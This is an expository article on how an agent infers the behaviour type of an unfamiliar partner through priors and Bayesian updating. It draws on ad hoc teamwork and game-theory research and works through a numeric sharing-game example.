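# Inferring the Behaviour Type of Unfamiliar Agents and Acting Cautiously Under Uncertainty

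## What a behaviour type is and why an agent has to guess it

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a robot, a trading program or a language model that can use tools. Agents often have to deal with other agents they have never met, whose workings they cannot inspect and with whom they have no prior agreement. An agent in this position can list several ways the stranger might behave, give each a probability, revise the probabilities as the stranger acts, and use all of them to decide how much to risk. Game theorists have studied this method since the 1960s, and AI researchers since the late 1990s. Both call each candidate behaviour a *type*.

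In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) built a small version of the problem. They gave two language-model agents a copy each of the same maze, with about half the squares hidden in each copy so that only the two together showed the whole. The agents could write to each other freely and had to agree on every move, but nobody told them how to name a square. In one run, the first agent gave positions as (row, column) without saying so, and the second read them as (column, row). The mismatch did not show at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), were the same either way. It still mattered, because one of the squares (1,2) and (2,1) was open and the other was a wall.

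Both agents in that run were copies of Grok 3, so they were only mildly unfamiliar to each other. The second agent needed to consider two hypotheses, that its partner put rows first or that it put columns first. It could then have worked out which was true from a single remark about an off-diagonal square whose contents it already knew.

### Learning from scratch, or assuming a copy of oneself

Without hypotheses, the agent would have to record what its partner does until a pattern appears. In their survey of the field, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) point out that this can take many observations, which an agent may not have the time or opportunity to collect.

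A little arithmetic shows how bad it gets. Suppose the two sides meet for ten rounds, each has two possible actions per round, and the partner may react to everything the agent has done so far. Before the tenth round the agent can have produced 512 different sequences of moves. Over all ten rounds the partner can face 1,023 different situations, so there are $2^{1023}$ deterministic ways for it to behave, a number with 308 digits. Watching one complete interaction settles what the partner does in ten of those situations and leaves the other 1,013 open. (If the partner may also randomise, the possibilities are uncountable.)

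*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) describes using a short list of types as concentrating on a relatively small set of points among infinitely many possible behaviours. A few observations can be enough to find the partner's true behaviour, or something close to it, but only if it is on the list.

The other shortcut is to assume that the stranger will do what the agent itself would do. Common training methods build in this assumption through self-play, in which a system learns alongside a copy of itself because that is the easiest partner to provide. *PopGen* (2026) shows how narrow the resulting experience can be. In one task, two agents had to meet at one of four landmarks. The researchers ran the training five times, each time producing four independent policies (learned rules of behaviour). In only one run did the four policies cover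 all the landmarks, and in another all four went west. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, the self-play pairs mostly put onions in the pot and rarely fetched a dish or scooped the soup. An agent that practises with such partners rarely meets one that takes the other roles.

The damage can also go unnoticed during training. In the competitive game of *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), two systems trained against each other. After 8,000 episodes, one of them won 73.5% of its games against an outside opponent that moved at random, which is about the easiest kind of opponent to face. After 12,000 episodes, it won only 21.6%. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout because the two had adapted to each other's habits at the same pace.

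Some agents do coordinate well with unfamiliar partners. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) compared simulated drivers from five independent training runs and found that they did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) mixed two language models in Hanabi, a cooperative card game scored out of 25. Teams of Grok 3 Mini alone averaged 14.9, teams of o4-mini alone averaged 11.3, and mixed teams scored in between, whereas older reinforcement-learning agents did significantly worse with strangers than with copies. Plausibly, roads and lanes settle most of the conventions a driver needs, and language models pick up many of the same conventions from overlapping training text. Assuming a like-minded partner carries little risk when something outside the agents has already coordinated them, but it is risky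 when there are four equally good landmarks and nothing to choose between them.

### The basic terms

The *history* is the record of states and actions so far. In the maze, it would contain every message and every agreed move. A *type* is a complete description of how the other agent might behave. For any history, it assigns a probability to each action open to that agent. Albrecht and colleagues suggest thinking of a type as a black-box program that takes the history as input and outputs action probabilities. The program need not be simple. Because it takes in the whole history, it can describe a partner that learns, retaliates, or keeps its own list of types for the agent.

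The *prior* is the set of probabilities the agent assigns to the types before it sees the partner act, and the *posterior* is the set it assigns after accounting for the observed actions. Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior by giving more weight to the types under which those actions were more likely. The *predictive probability* of the partner's next action is the average of the types' predictions, each weighted by that type's posterior probability.

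A *best response* is the action or strategy with the highest expected payoff against a given behaviour, or against a given belief about behaviour. It is only as good as the belief behind it. The *safety value* ignores beliefs altogether. It is the highest expected payoff the agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do:

$$v=\max_{\sigma}\,\min_{\tau}\;\mathbb{E}[u(\sigma,\tau)]$$

Here $\sigma$ ranges over the agent's own strategies, $\tau$ over everything the others might do, and $u$ is the agent's payoff. Early chess programs took a similar approach, choosing each move as if the opponent would always find the best reply. Albrecht and Stone recount that researchers then noticed that real opponents have weaknesses, and that a program that modelled those weaknesses could do better than one that prepared for the worst. The subject is about the tradeoff between these two ways of playing.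 A best response can earn more than the safety value when the agent's belief about the others is right, but much less when it is wrong.

### From Bayesian games to ad hoc teamwork

The economist John Harsanyi introduced types to remove an infinite regress. Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. The first firm's price depends on what it expects the second's costs to be, on what it thinks the second expects the first's costs to be, and so on without end. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) combines everything private about a player, including its payoffs and beliefs, into a single bundle of attributes, and each possible value of that bundle is a type. The theorist then treats the game as though it began with a lottery that draws a type for every player and shows each player only its own. Everyone knows the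 lottery's odds, so each player can use them and its own type to work out what to expect of the others, which removes the regress.

The weak point is the assumption that all players know the true distribution of types. According to Albrecht and colleagues, who heard it from the game theorist Reinhard Selten, this assumption made the idea controversial at the time because it was unclear why players would know the distribution.

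Later theorists asked whether players could do without that knowledge and learn from play instead. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied infinitely repeated games in which each player starts with its own beliefs about the others' strategies. They showed that if, roughly, no player gives probability zero to something that can really happen, Bayesian updating leads in the long run to accurate predictions of play. If every player also best-responds to its beliefs, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone. The theorem does not guarantee either outcome within the first ten rounds.

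AI researchers came to this problem through engineering. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) expected that robots and software agents would soon stay in use for long periods, and would still be useful after their behaviour could no longer be easily changed. Rescue robots from different countries might arrive at the same earthquake site, and a commercial agent might have to work with older programs that could not be altered. They compared this to strangers rushing to help an injured cyclist in a park, without a common language and without knowing who has a phone or knows first aid. They challenged the field to build an agent that could join such a team, and proposed a way to test it. An evaluator draws a team that can do the task, replaces one random member with the candidate agent, and measures how well the team does. The evaluator repeats this with other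 teams and tasks, then compares candidates by total score. The candidate cannot choose its teammates or improve their programming.

This became the research area called ad hoc teamwork, which is still active. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for the field, defines the task as coordinating with teammates whose behaviour is competent but unknown, and notes that researchers still lack a standard set of teammates to test against. This definition assumes that teammates are competent, and Stone and colleagues assume that everyone on the team wants the same thing. An unfamiliar agent outside research settings may meet neither condition.

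### The stochastic Bayesian game

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, joined the two lines of work. Harsanyi's games have types but no changing environment. Stochastic games, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, have an environment that changes with the players' actions but no types. The combination, the *stochastic Bayesian game*, consists of:

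- a set of states, with one initial state and some terminal states that end the game;
- for each player, a set of actions, a set of types, a payoff function, and a strategy $\pi_j(H,a_j,\theta_j)$, which is the probability that player $j$ takes action $a_j$ after history $H$ if its type is $\theta_j$;
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that joint action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
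- a probability distribution that assigns types to players.

In each state, the distribution assigns every player a type, and each player learns only its own. (Usually, a player keeps the same type throughout the game.) The players then act simultaneously, each choosing an action with the probabilities its type specifies for the history so far. Each player receives its payoff, the state changes, and the process repeats until the game reaches a terminal state.

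The important difference from Harsanyi's model is that the agent knows the states, the actions and its own payoffs, but neither the partner's true set of types nor the distribution over them. Instead, it has a list of hypothesised types, which someone had to supply, and a prior over that list. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's algorithm for this setting, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), plans ahead by weighting each hypothesised type's predicted actions by that type's posterior probability. They also dropped the search for an equilibrium, because an equilibrium prescribes behaviour for every player and the agent controls only one.

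### Behaviour or private payoffs

"Type" has two easily confused uses in this literature. In much of economics, a type is a set of private payoffs, such as those of a firm with low costs or a bidder who values a painting highly. To predict a player's actions from its type, one must also assume that the player maximises its expected payoff and specify what it believes about everyone else.

A behaviour type directly specifies how an agent will act. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, gives the example of a firm that exerts high effort in every period whatever happens, and calls this "a type described by behavior (not payoffs)". Another of Mailath's examples comes from a 1982 model by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, in which each player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma thinks there is some chance that the opponent mechanically plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the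 other side's last move. The model doesn't specify why the opponent would do this. In a stochastic Bayesian game, a type fixes both a payoff function and a strategy, a double role that Albrecht and colleagues trace to Harsanyi's own definitions. But an agent needs only the strategy to predict what its partner will do.

Leaving out the payoffs lets an agent model strangers without assuming that they are rational, which people often aren't and a program with a bug isn't either. The disadvantage is that a behaviour type must already specify what the partner would do after every history, whereas an agent that knows what a partner wants can reason about situations the partner has never been in. For example, one partner may keep small promises because it always keeps promises, while another keeps them while it waits for a promise worth breaking. These are two different behaviour types because the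 partners would act differently once a large enough promise came along. Until then, both types assign the same probabilities to everything the agent sees, so the agent can't tell them apart by watching.

### The sharing game

Suppose an agent interacts with a partner for ten rounds. In each round, the agent stakes 0, 0.1 or 1 unit of some resource, such as computing time, on the partner's promise to return the favour. If the partner keeps the promise, the agent gains the amount staked. If not, the agent loses five times that amount. If the agent stakes nothing, it gains and loses nothing, but it also learns nothing about the partner, who has no promise to keep or break.

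The agent considers two types of partner. A reliable partner honours a stake 95% of the time and an unreliable one 40% of the time, independently in each round and regardless of the stake's size. The agent's prior is one half for each type.

Write $q$ for the probability that the partner honours the next stake. A full stake then has an expected payoff of

$$q\cdot 1-(1-q)\cdot 5=6q-5,$$

which is positive only when $q$ exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. The small stake is worth a tenth as much and has the same threshold. Before the first round $q$ is the average of 0.95 and 0.40, which is 0.675, well short of what the agent needs.

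| Stake | Reliable partner | Unreliable partner | Even prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | +0.07 | −0.26 | −0.095 |
| 1 | +0.70 | −2.60 | −0.95 |

Expected payoff per round.

An agent does best to stake 1 every round with a partner known to be reliable, for an expected total of 7 over ten rounds, and to stake nothing with one known to be unreliable. Mistaking an unreliable partner for a reliable one is much worse than the reverse. Staking 1 in all ten rounds with an unreliable partner loses 26 on average, while staking nothing with a reliable partner forgoes an expected gain of 7. So it is not enough to think the partner *probably* reliable, because $q$ exceeds 5/6 only when the posterior probability of the reliable type exceeds 26/33, or about 79%.

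The safety value of the game is 0. The agent can guarantee 0 by never staking anything, but it cannot guarantee more, because a partner that never honours a promise would turn any positive stake into a loss. An agent that knew the partner's type before the first round would earn 7 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 3.5. An agent that has to infer the type from the partner's actions cannot do better than that on average, and it has to risk something to learn the type.

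## Where the candidate types and the first beliefs come from

In the sharing game, the agent's two candidate types and even prior are given as part of the example. In practice, someone has to list the candidate types before the stranger makes its first move, and then assign each a probability.

### Writing, generating or learning a list

The simplest source of candidate types is a person who knows the task. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2019) gives the example of playing rock-paper-scissors against a stranger. Experience suggests a few rules that people follow, such as copying the opponent's last move or playing whatever would have won the last round. Each rule can become a candidate type. A list made this way takes little effort to make and is easy to read, but it contains only the types the expert thought of.

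A program can also generate types from the rules of the task. Albrecht and colleagues did this for games with two players and two actions each. One of their generators builds agents that aim for a particular sequence of joint moves. Some of these agents punish a player who departs from the sequence, some don't, and some respond by playing cautiously for the rest of the game. Two other generators evolve small decision trees and neural networks over many generations, favouring candidates that earn high payoffs and differ from the rest. Without the second criterion, the trees came out nearly identical, which made a set of them hardly more useful than a single type.

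An agent that has had partners before can learn types from them. *Making Friends on the Fly*, by Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, tested a system called PLASTIC, which became the model for much of the later work. The test was a game where four predators hunt a prey on a grid. PLASTIC controlled one predator, and programs that students had written for a class assignment controlled the others. Beforehand, PLASTIC observed each of 29 kinds of teammate for 50,000 steps and learned a decision tree for each that predicted the teammate's next move from its last two moves and the positions of the other animals.

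For the main test, the researchers removed the tree for the current teammates, leaving PLASTIC with the other 28. It did somewhat worse than with the right tree included, but still caught more prey than the students' program did in its place. With only four types, hand-written by human experts and none of them correct, PLASTIC still averaged 13.4 catches in 500 steps, against 10.0 for the students' program. Students in one class may write similar programs, so the researchers also tested PLASTIC with teammates from a separate set, and it again did better than the programs it replaced.

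Simulated robot soccer was too complex for this kind of planning, so PLASTIC practised for 100,000 episodes with each of seven independently written teams and learned a policy for playing with each. On joining a team, it watched how the players moved to work out which team it was. After five episodes, it rated the right team most probable 90% of the time. An agent that instead tried out the seven policies and tracked how well each did needed about 12,000 episodes to overtake a single policy trained on all the teams. But the team PLASTIC joined was always one of the seven, so the soccer results show that it could quickly recognise a team it had practised with, not that it could play with an unfamiliar one.

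Neves and Sardinha (2022), in *Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates*, extended the soccer version to teammates very unlike any in the library, by adapting old policies during play. *RecBayes* (2025) describes two other successors. One can identify a known team from the state of the game when the agent can't see its teammates' actions, and the other can do so from their actions when the agent can't see the whole state. (Many recent systems replace the explicit list with learned vectors, which a later section covers.)

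### Skill, eyesight and other quantities inside a type

Partners can differ by degree, for example in skill. An agent could list a hundred copies of one type, each with a different skill level, but it would have to store and run them all. *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) instead describes an agent that keeps one copy of each type and a running estimate of its parameters.

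The test was a grid game in which agents collect items together. A group can lift an item only if its members' skill levels add up to at least the item's level. The list of candidate types had two types of leader, which choose their own targets, and two types of follower, which guess where another agent is heading and go there too. Each type had three unknown numbers: its skill level, how far it could see and how wide its field of view was.

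After each observed move, the agent picks one of the four types and adjusts that type's parameters to fit the partner's behaviour better. It then updates the probabilities of all four types, using each type's current parameter estimates. Adjusting one type at a time took about a quarter of the computing time of adjusting all four, and the agent completed about as many tasks.

The agent's performance depended on how it chose which type to adjust. When it picked types in proportion to their probability, the probabilities often became lopsided early on, so it kept refining the most probable type and neglected the true one. It usually did better with a rule that favoured the types whose estimates were changing most but still sometimes picked the others.

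In the smaller of two worlds, an agent that knew the correct parameter values for the true type completed 98% of its tasks, while one that used fixed random values completed 71%. In the larger world, the figures were 79% and 41%. With enough computing time, the best estimation method came close to the higher figure in each world.

However, the agent was often nearly certain of the wrong type, because the right type with the wrong eyesight parameters can predict worse than a wrong type. The agent started with a probability of 0.25 on each type. By the end, the true type had an average probability of 0.31 with random parameters and 0.48 with the best estimation method (0.57 with more computing time). Under every method, the most probable type, right or wrong, averaged more than 0.9.

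The same issue arises in the sharing game. With the two fixed types and an even prior, two honoured stakes in a row are enough to make a full stake worthwhile. Suppose the agent instead considers one type that honours stakes at an unknown rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. After $k$ honoured stakes and no broken ones, the predictive probability of another honoured stake is

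$$\frac{k+1}{k+2},$$

which exceeds the required 5/6 only from $k=5$. The two-type list gets there faster because it already assumes a great deal, for instance that no partner honours 70% of stakes.

### Types defined by ability or goals

Learning a partner's policy in one task does little to predict what they will do in the next. If someone always leaves the heavy box to a household robot, it helps the robot to know whether they can't lift it or prefer not to, because only inability would reveal much about how they will act in other tasks that involve lifting.

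Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, describe a partner by a set of yes-or-no abilities, such as being able to pick things up in the kitchen. Abilities alone don't predict actions, so the agent uses the shared goal and a planner to work out what a team with those abilities would do. After each task, it draws 500 possible sets of abilities, simulates the task with each, and keeps the sets whose simulated run resembles what happened. The share of kept sets that include an ability becomes the probability that the partner has it. The household task had 20 abilities, which gives more than a million possible sets, and the agent draws only a small fraction of them. But because it scores each ability separately, it can arrive at a combination it never drew.

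In the household simulation, the agent's estimates were nearly perfect after five tasks. The partner could overrule the agent when their plans conflicted, and at first it overruled about 75% of actions. That share fell below 30% for a partner with most abilities and below 5% for a partner with few. In Overcooked, the agent also learned to stop giving its partner impossible jobs, but the rate of corrections barely changed for two of three kinds of partner. There are many equally good ways to divide up the cooking, and the agent can't tell which one a partner will choose just from knowing what that partner can do.

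People's abilities were harder still to infer. Fifteen participants played 225 episodes of Overcooked with some abilities switched off. The original method compared each player with a single ideal plan and misjudged 46% to 75% of the abilities, depending on which were missing. Comparing players with up to 50 varied plans cut this to between 27% and 39%. For players who couldn't handle any of the three vegetables, the improved method misjudged 29% of the abilities. This was barely better than assuming they could do everything, which would have misjudged 30%, because they lacked three of the ten abilities.

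Types can also be defined by the partner's possible goals, which capture some of what abilities leave out. The agent then infers which goal best explains the partner's actions so far. It must still make an assumption about how well the partner pursues its goal, and the single ideal plan failed with people because it got this assumption wrong. There can also be too many hypotheses. Albrecht and Stone note in their survey that when goals break down into layers of smaller steps, the number of possible plans can grow exponentially.

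### How much the prior matters

Albrecht and colleagues tested whether it is safe to give every type the same prior, since a few observations can change a belief dramatically. They used 78 repeated games, covering every essentially different way for two players with two actions each to rank the four outcomes from 1 to 4. HBA, the planning algorithm from the previous section, played one side with a list of ten types that always included the opponent's true type. It played 100 rounds against generated types and 10,000 rounds against players that learned from its past moves.

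The researchers compared ten priors. Besides the uniform prior, there was a random one that gave half the types a probability of 0.0001 each and spread the rest evenly. The other eight came from the payoffs. The "utility" prior, for example, takes the payoff $U(\theta)$ that HBA could earn in five rounds if it played optimally against type $\theta$, and sets

$$P(\theta)\propto U(\theta)^{10}.$$

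If HBA can earn 20 against one type and 18 against another, the first type gets almost three times the probability of the second. Similar priors favoured types that would do well themselves, or types for which both they and HBA would do well. Four other priors used linear programming to limit the loss from planning against the wrong type.

HBA often identified the other player's true type within three to five rounds, and in most cases within twenty, but the prior could still significantly affect payoffs long afterwards. Different priors led HBA to make different opening moves. The other player began adapting to those moves before HBA had identified the true type, and the game settled into a different pattern.

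Planning further ahead could shrink or enlarge this effect. If it planned far enough ahead, HBA could detect that its opening moves had been a mistake and steer play towards a better outcome. At intermediate depths, it detected differences between types that shallower planning would miss, so changing the prior changed its opening moves more often. Computing time grows exponentially with depth, so planning far enough ahead to correct a bad opening may be infeasible.

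The automatically computed priors did help, in the sense that each tended to promote what it had been built from. The utility prior consistently raised HBA's own payoff relative to the uniform prior, and the prior based on the other player's payoff raised that player's. The random prior had no consistent effect, so merely concentrating on fewer types was not what helped. (The main comparison counted how often a prior did significantly better, which doesn't reveal how much better.)

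This seems odd, because the utility prior contains no information about who the partner is. Albrecht and colleagues suggest that it works as a kind of optimism. HBA starts by acting as though its partner will let it get a high payoff. It benefits if the partner does, and otherwise it soon corrects its belief.

A false belief can help an agent in the sharing game if the agent stakes 1 whenever the expected payoff for that round is positive, and nothing otherwise. With an even prior, this agent never stakes anything, so it learns nothing and earns 0. If it wrongly starts 90% sure that the partner is reliable, it earns about 6.4 on average with a reliable partner and loses about 5.1 with an unreliable one before it has seen enough evidence to stop. When half of all partners are reliable, its average gain is about 0.6. An agent that plans several rounds ahead can take account of what it would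 learn from a stake, so it has less need of the false belief.

But whether optimism is safe depends on the payoffs. Over five rounds of the sharing game, the best the agent can do is 3.5 with a reliable partner and 0 with an unreliable one. The utility prior would therefore give the unreliable type a probability of 0, and the agent would stake 1 in every round whatever happened, losing 26 on average to an unreliable partner. This couldn't happen in the 78 games because every payoff was at least 1.

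The corresponding linear-programming prior is far more cautious. Treating a reliable partner as unreliable for five rounds forgoes 3.5, while the opposite mistake costs 13. The prior $p$ for the reliable type that makes the larger of the two expected losses as small as possible satisfies

$$3.5(1-p)=13p,$$

which gives $p\approx0.21$. So two automatic methods, starting from the same payoffs, produce priors of 100% and 21%. Neither is an estimate of how many strangers are reliable.

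### A prior for a complete stranger

Suppose the agent begins with small stakes of 0.1 and moves to a full stake once its posterior justifies one. The table compares the 21% prior with a uniform prior and with one based on the agent's own records, in which nine in ten earlier partners were reliable. If the partner is reliable, the agent forgoes 0.63 on average in each round it plays at a small stake instead of a full one.

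| Prior for "reliable" | Honoured small stakes needed in a row | Minimum expected cost with a reliable partner | Chance that an unreliable partner honours that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (experience) | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 50% (uniform) | 2 | 1.26 | 16% |
| 21% (pessimistic) | 4 | 2.52 | 3% |

The experience-based prior is the best of these if the stranger comes from the same population as the partners in the records. If not, the agent risks a full loss in the first round, and with an unreliable partner it loses 2.6 on average. Even accurate records can mislead, since they cover only the partners the agent happened to meet or was willing to deal with.

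A uniform prior depends on how the list of types is divided, so it isn't neutral. If an expert splits the unreliable type into three versions that honour 30%, 40% and 50% of stakes, the prior for "reliable" drops from a half to a quarter, even though nobody has learned anything about the partner.

Pessimism forgoes gains with good partners and can also keep an agent from discovering that its pessimism is mistaken. In the household experiments, Tisnikar and colleagues included a pessimistic agent that credited its partner with an ability only after seeing the partner use it. This agent learned, though more slowly than their own method, which started with a probability of 80% for each ability. An optimistic agent assumed full ability and never revised that assumption. The partner helped the pessimistic agent learn by overruling it whenever their plans conflicted, which revealed abilities that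 the agent would not have called on. A pessimistic agent that stakes nothing in the sharing game gets no such corrections.

The agent should base its prior on records of comparable strangers if it has them. Otherwise, an even prior over a few clearly different types seems a reasonable default, provided the agent starts with small stakes. Given the payoffs, the agent must already be 79% sure before it makes a full stake, so lowering the prior just because mistakes cause large losses would count those losses twice.

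### Keeping every type above zero

Later evidence can correct these priors only for types that start with a positive probability. Bayes' rule multiplies each type's probability by the probability of the observed action under that type, so a type that starts at zero stays at zero. Albrecht and colleagues show that Kalai and Lehrer's result also holds for HBA if the partner has one fixed type, that type is on the list, and every listed type starts with a positive probability.

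A positive prior can still be too small. If the agent gives the unreliable type a prior of 0.0001 and the partner breaks every promise from the start, the agent keeps staking the full amount through four broken promises and loses 20 units before it stops.

A type can also drop to zero during play, if it rules out an action that the partner then takes. This is a particular danger when the agent is still estimating parameters, because the true type may have ruled the action out only on account of a bad estimate. Albrecht and Stone avoid it by adding 0.01 to the probability of every action and rescaling. PLASTIC uses a gentler update, which multiplies each type's weight by

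$$1-\eta\,(1-P(a\mid\theta)),$$

where $P(a\mid\theta)$ is the probability that type $\theta$ gave to the observed action $a$, and $\eta$ is at most 0.5. A single wrong prediction can then at worst halve a type's weight before rescaling. Barrett and colleagues chose this because the standard rule can eliminate a good model for one mistake while sparing a poor one that guesses almost at random. The price is that the agent takes longer to settle on the right type.

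Finally, a type's probability can become so small over a long interaction that the computer rounds it to zero, and a programmer can also set it to zero by deleting unlikely types to save time. Giving every type a small minimum probability prevents both, but it doesn't help with behaviours that were never on the list of types.

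## How observed actions revise the belief

Once the agent has a list of types and a prior $P(\theta)$, it can revise the probabilities after each action it observes. Suppose the partner has taken the actions $a^0,\dots,a^{t-1}$, and write $H^\tau$ for the history just before action $a^\tau$. Bayes' rule for types is

$$\Pr(\theta\mid H^t)=\frac{L(H^t\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}L(H^t\mid\theta')\,P(\theta')},\qquad L(H^t\mid\theta)=\prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\pi(H^\tau,a^\tau,\theta).$$

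The likelihood $L$ measures how well type $\theta$ accounts for the partner's past actions. The agent computes it by multiplying together the probabilities that the type gave to each of those actions. The denominator only rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Albrecht and colleagues call this the *product posterior* to distinguish it from two other rules that combine the same probabilities differently.

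### Four stakes in the sharing game

Suppose the partner honours the agent's first three stakes and then breaks its promise on the fourth. After the first honoured stake, the probability that the partner is reliable rises from 0.50 to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.40}=\frac{0.475}{0.675}\approx0.70.$$

Each posterior is the prior for the next stake. If $p$ is the current probability of the reliable type, the probability that the next stake is honoured is $0.95p+0.40(1-p)$.

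| Observed so far | Probability of "reliable" | Predictive probability | Expected payoff of a full stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.675 | −0.95 |
| 1 honoured | 0.70 | 0.787 | −0.28 |
| 2 honoured | 0.85 | 0.867 | +0.20 |
| 3 honoured | 0.93 | 0.912 | +0.47 |
| 3 honoured, 1 broken | 0.53 | 0.690 | −0.86 |

The 0.93 means that if half of all strangers are reliable, then 93% of the strangers who honour their first three stakes are reliable.

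One broken promise undoes almost all of this. Each honoured stake multiplies the odds of "reliable" against "unreliable" by 0.95/0.40, or 2.375. Each broken promise multiplies them by 0.05/0.60, or one twelfth, which cancels nearly three honoured stakes. The agent then needs two more honoured stakes before a full stake is worthwhile again. The drop is this large because the reliable type is defined as breaking only one promise in twenty. If reliable partners honoured 85% of stakes, a broken promise would divide the odds by only four.

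On geometric average, each stake roughly doubles the odds in favour of "reliable" if the partner is reliable, and cuts them to about a third of their previous value if the partner is unreliable. Because these changes compound, a handful of rounds is often enough to identify the partner's type.

But it should compound only if the rounds are independent, as both types assume. Perhaps the partner honoured the first three stakes because it happened to have spare computing time that afternoon. The agent has then counted something closer to one piece of evidence three times. Bayes' rule can't correct this, because neither type on the list allows for conditions, such as spare computing time, that affect several rounds at once.

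The order of events doesn't matter here because neither type's action probabilities depend on the history. It does matter for a type such as tit-for-tat, whose action probabilities depend on what the agent did just before.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types*, point out that a type must give each action one definite probability for any given history. A programmer could easily break this requirement by accident. For example, a type might normally choose the better of two actions but pick at random one time in five. Its program should output 0.9 and 0.1. If the program instead first decides at random which rule to follow, it will output 1 and 0 four times in five. If the partner takes the action given probability 0 in one of those rounds, the product becomes zero, even if the type is correct.

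### Correct predictions without the true type

The product rule leads to accurate predictions in the long run if the partner has one fixed type, that type is on the list, and every listed type starts with a probability above zero. Albrecht and colleagues derived this from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem by treating the environment as one more player, whose actions are the changes in state.

More precisely, let $P_{\text{true}}$ be the real probability that play continues in some particular way for ever, and $P_{\text{agent}}$ the probability that the agent gives to the same continuation. For any $\varepsilon>0$, however small, there is a time after which

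$$(1-\varepsilon)\,P_{\text{agent}}\;\le\;P_{\text{true}}\;\le\;(1+\varepsilon)\,P_{\text{agent}}$$

for every continuation that can really happen.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent learns its partner's type. Albrecht and colleagues give an example with two actions, C and D. Both of the partner's possible types play C if the agent has just played C. If the agent has just played D, one type switches permanently to D with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. An agent that always plays C therefore predicts its partner perfectly but never learns the partner's type.

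Experimenting doesn't always reveal the partner's type either. Suppose the agent starts with even odds and plays D once, and the partner immediately switches to D permanently. The harsher type was five times as likely to respond this way, so the agent's belief in the harsher type rises to 5/6. It stays there because both types now act identically. If the partner is the milder type, the agent will predict every later move correctly but remain 83% sure of the wrong type.

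This would be harmless if the agent only had to forecast, but to plan, it must also estimate what would happen after actions it has not taken. In the example, an agent that has always played C may consider playing D once. Whether that gamble is reasonable depends on whether the chance of permanent retaliation is 10% or 50%, and the agent can't learn which from its record of perfect predictions.

### When the partner is learning too

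An expert might include a partner's true type in the list of possible types if the partner runs a fixed program. Doing so is harder if the partner also keeps a list of types and best-responds to its beliefs, because its behaviour then depends on its predictions of the agent's actions.

No agent can learn to predict every possible partner. Nachbar (1996) gives a short proof in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*. For any rule that forecasts a partner's choice between two actions, Left and Right, there is a possible partner who plays Left whenever the rule gives Left a probability of one half or less, and Right otherwise. The forecast is then wrong by at least one half in every round. So an agent has to choose a limited set of partners it could learn to predict, and the real partner may not be in it.

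Nachbar illustrates how this goes wrong with matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails; the first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Each player considers three types of opponent: one that always plays heads, one that always plays tails, and one that tosses a fair coin every round. Each gives all three types a positive probability, so each could learn to predict any of them. However, none of the three is a best response to such a belief. A player should watch what the other does and exploit it, but neither player considers an opponent that does this.

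Suppose both play heads in the first round. The first player expects more heads and keeps playing heads. The second player also expects more heads, but switches to tails in order to differ. After two rounds, the first player has seen one head and one tail, which eliminates both constant types and leaves it certain that its opponent is tossing a coin. Heads and tails do equally well against a fair coin, so the first player has no reason to stop playing heads, and it loses every later round. This happens even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly, because its list of possible types doesn't include its opponent's actual type.

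A longer list would not help, because Nachbar proved that in many games, including matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, no beliefs can let both players learn to predict every listed strategy and also have a best response that is itself listed. For some of these games, the proof also requires the players to be sufficiently impatient. The result applies to lists that are not tailored to the payoffs, do not favour one player and do not leave out trivial variants of a listed strategy.

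*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) gives a clearer version of the argument. For any strategy the agent might use, there is an opposing strategy, its "evil twin", against which the agent would do badly. If the agent could learn to predict the evil twin, it would eventually see that it should change its strategy. So if the evil twin is on the list, as it will be on any even-handed list, a strategy that the agent never changes can't be optimal. Adding more complicated strategies to the list only makes the best response more complicated still. This version also covers players who randomise or settle for a nearly optimal strategy.

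How much this matters depends on the game. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that an evil twin often hurts itself too. If two players both earn something when they choose different actions and nothing when they choose the same one, a partner that keeps copying the agent's choice hurts the agent but also earns nothing itself. If both players optimise, they never need to learn to predict such behaviour. Norman shows that the conflict then disappears in many coordination games but remains in matching pennies, where the evil twin profits from its behaviour.

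This is encouraging for ad hoc teamwork, where everyone wants the same outcome. But it relies on the partner choosing its actions well, and behaviour types are useful partly because they don't require that assumption.

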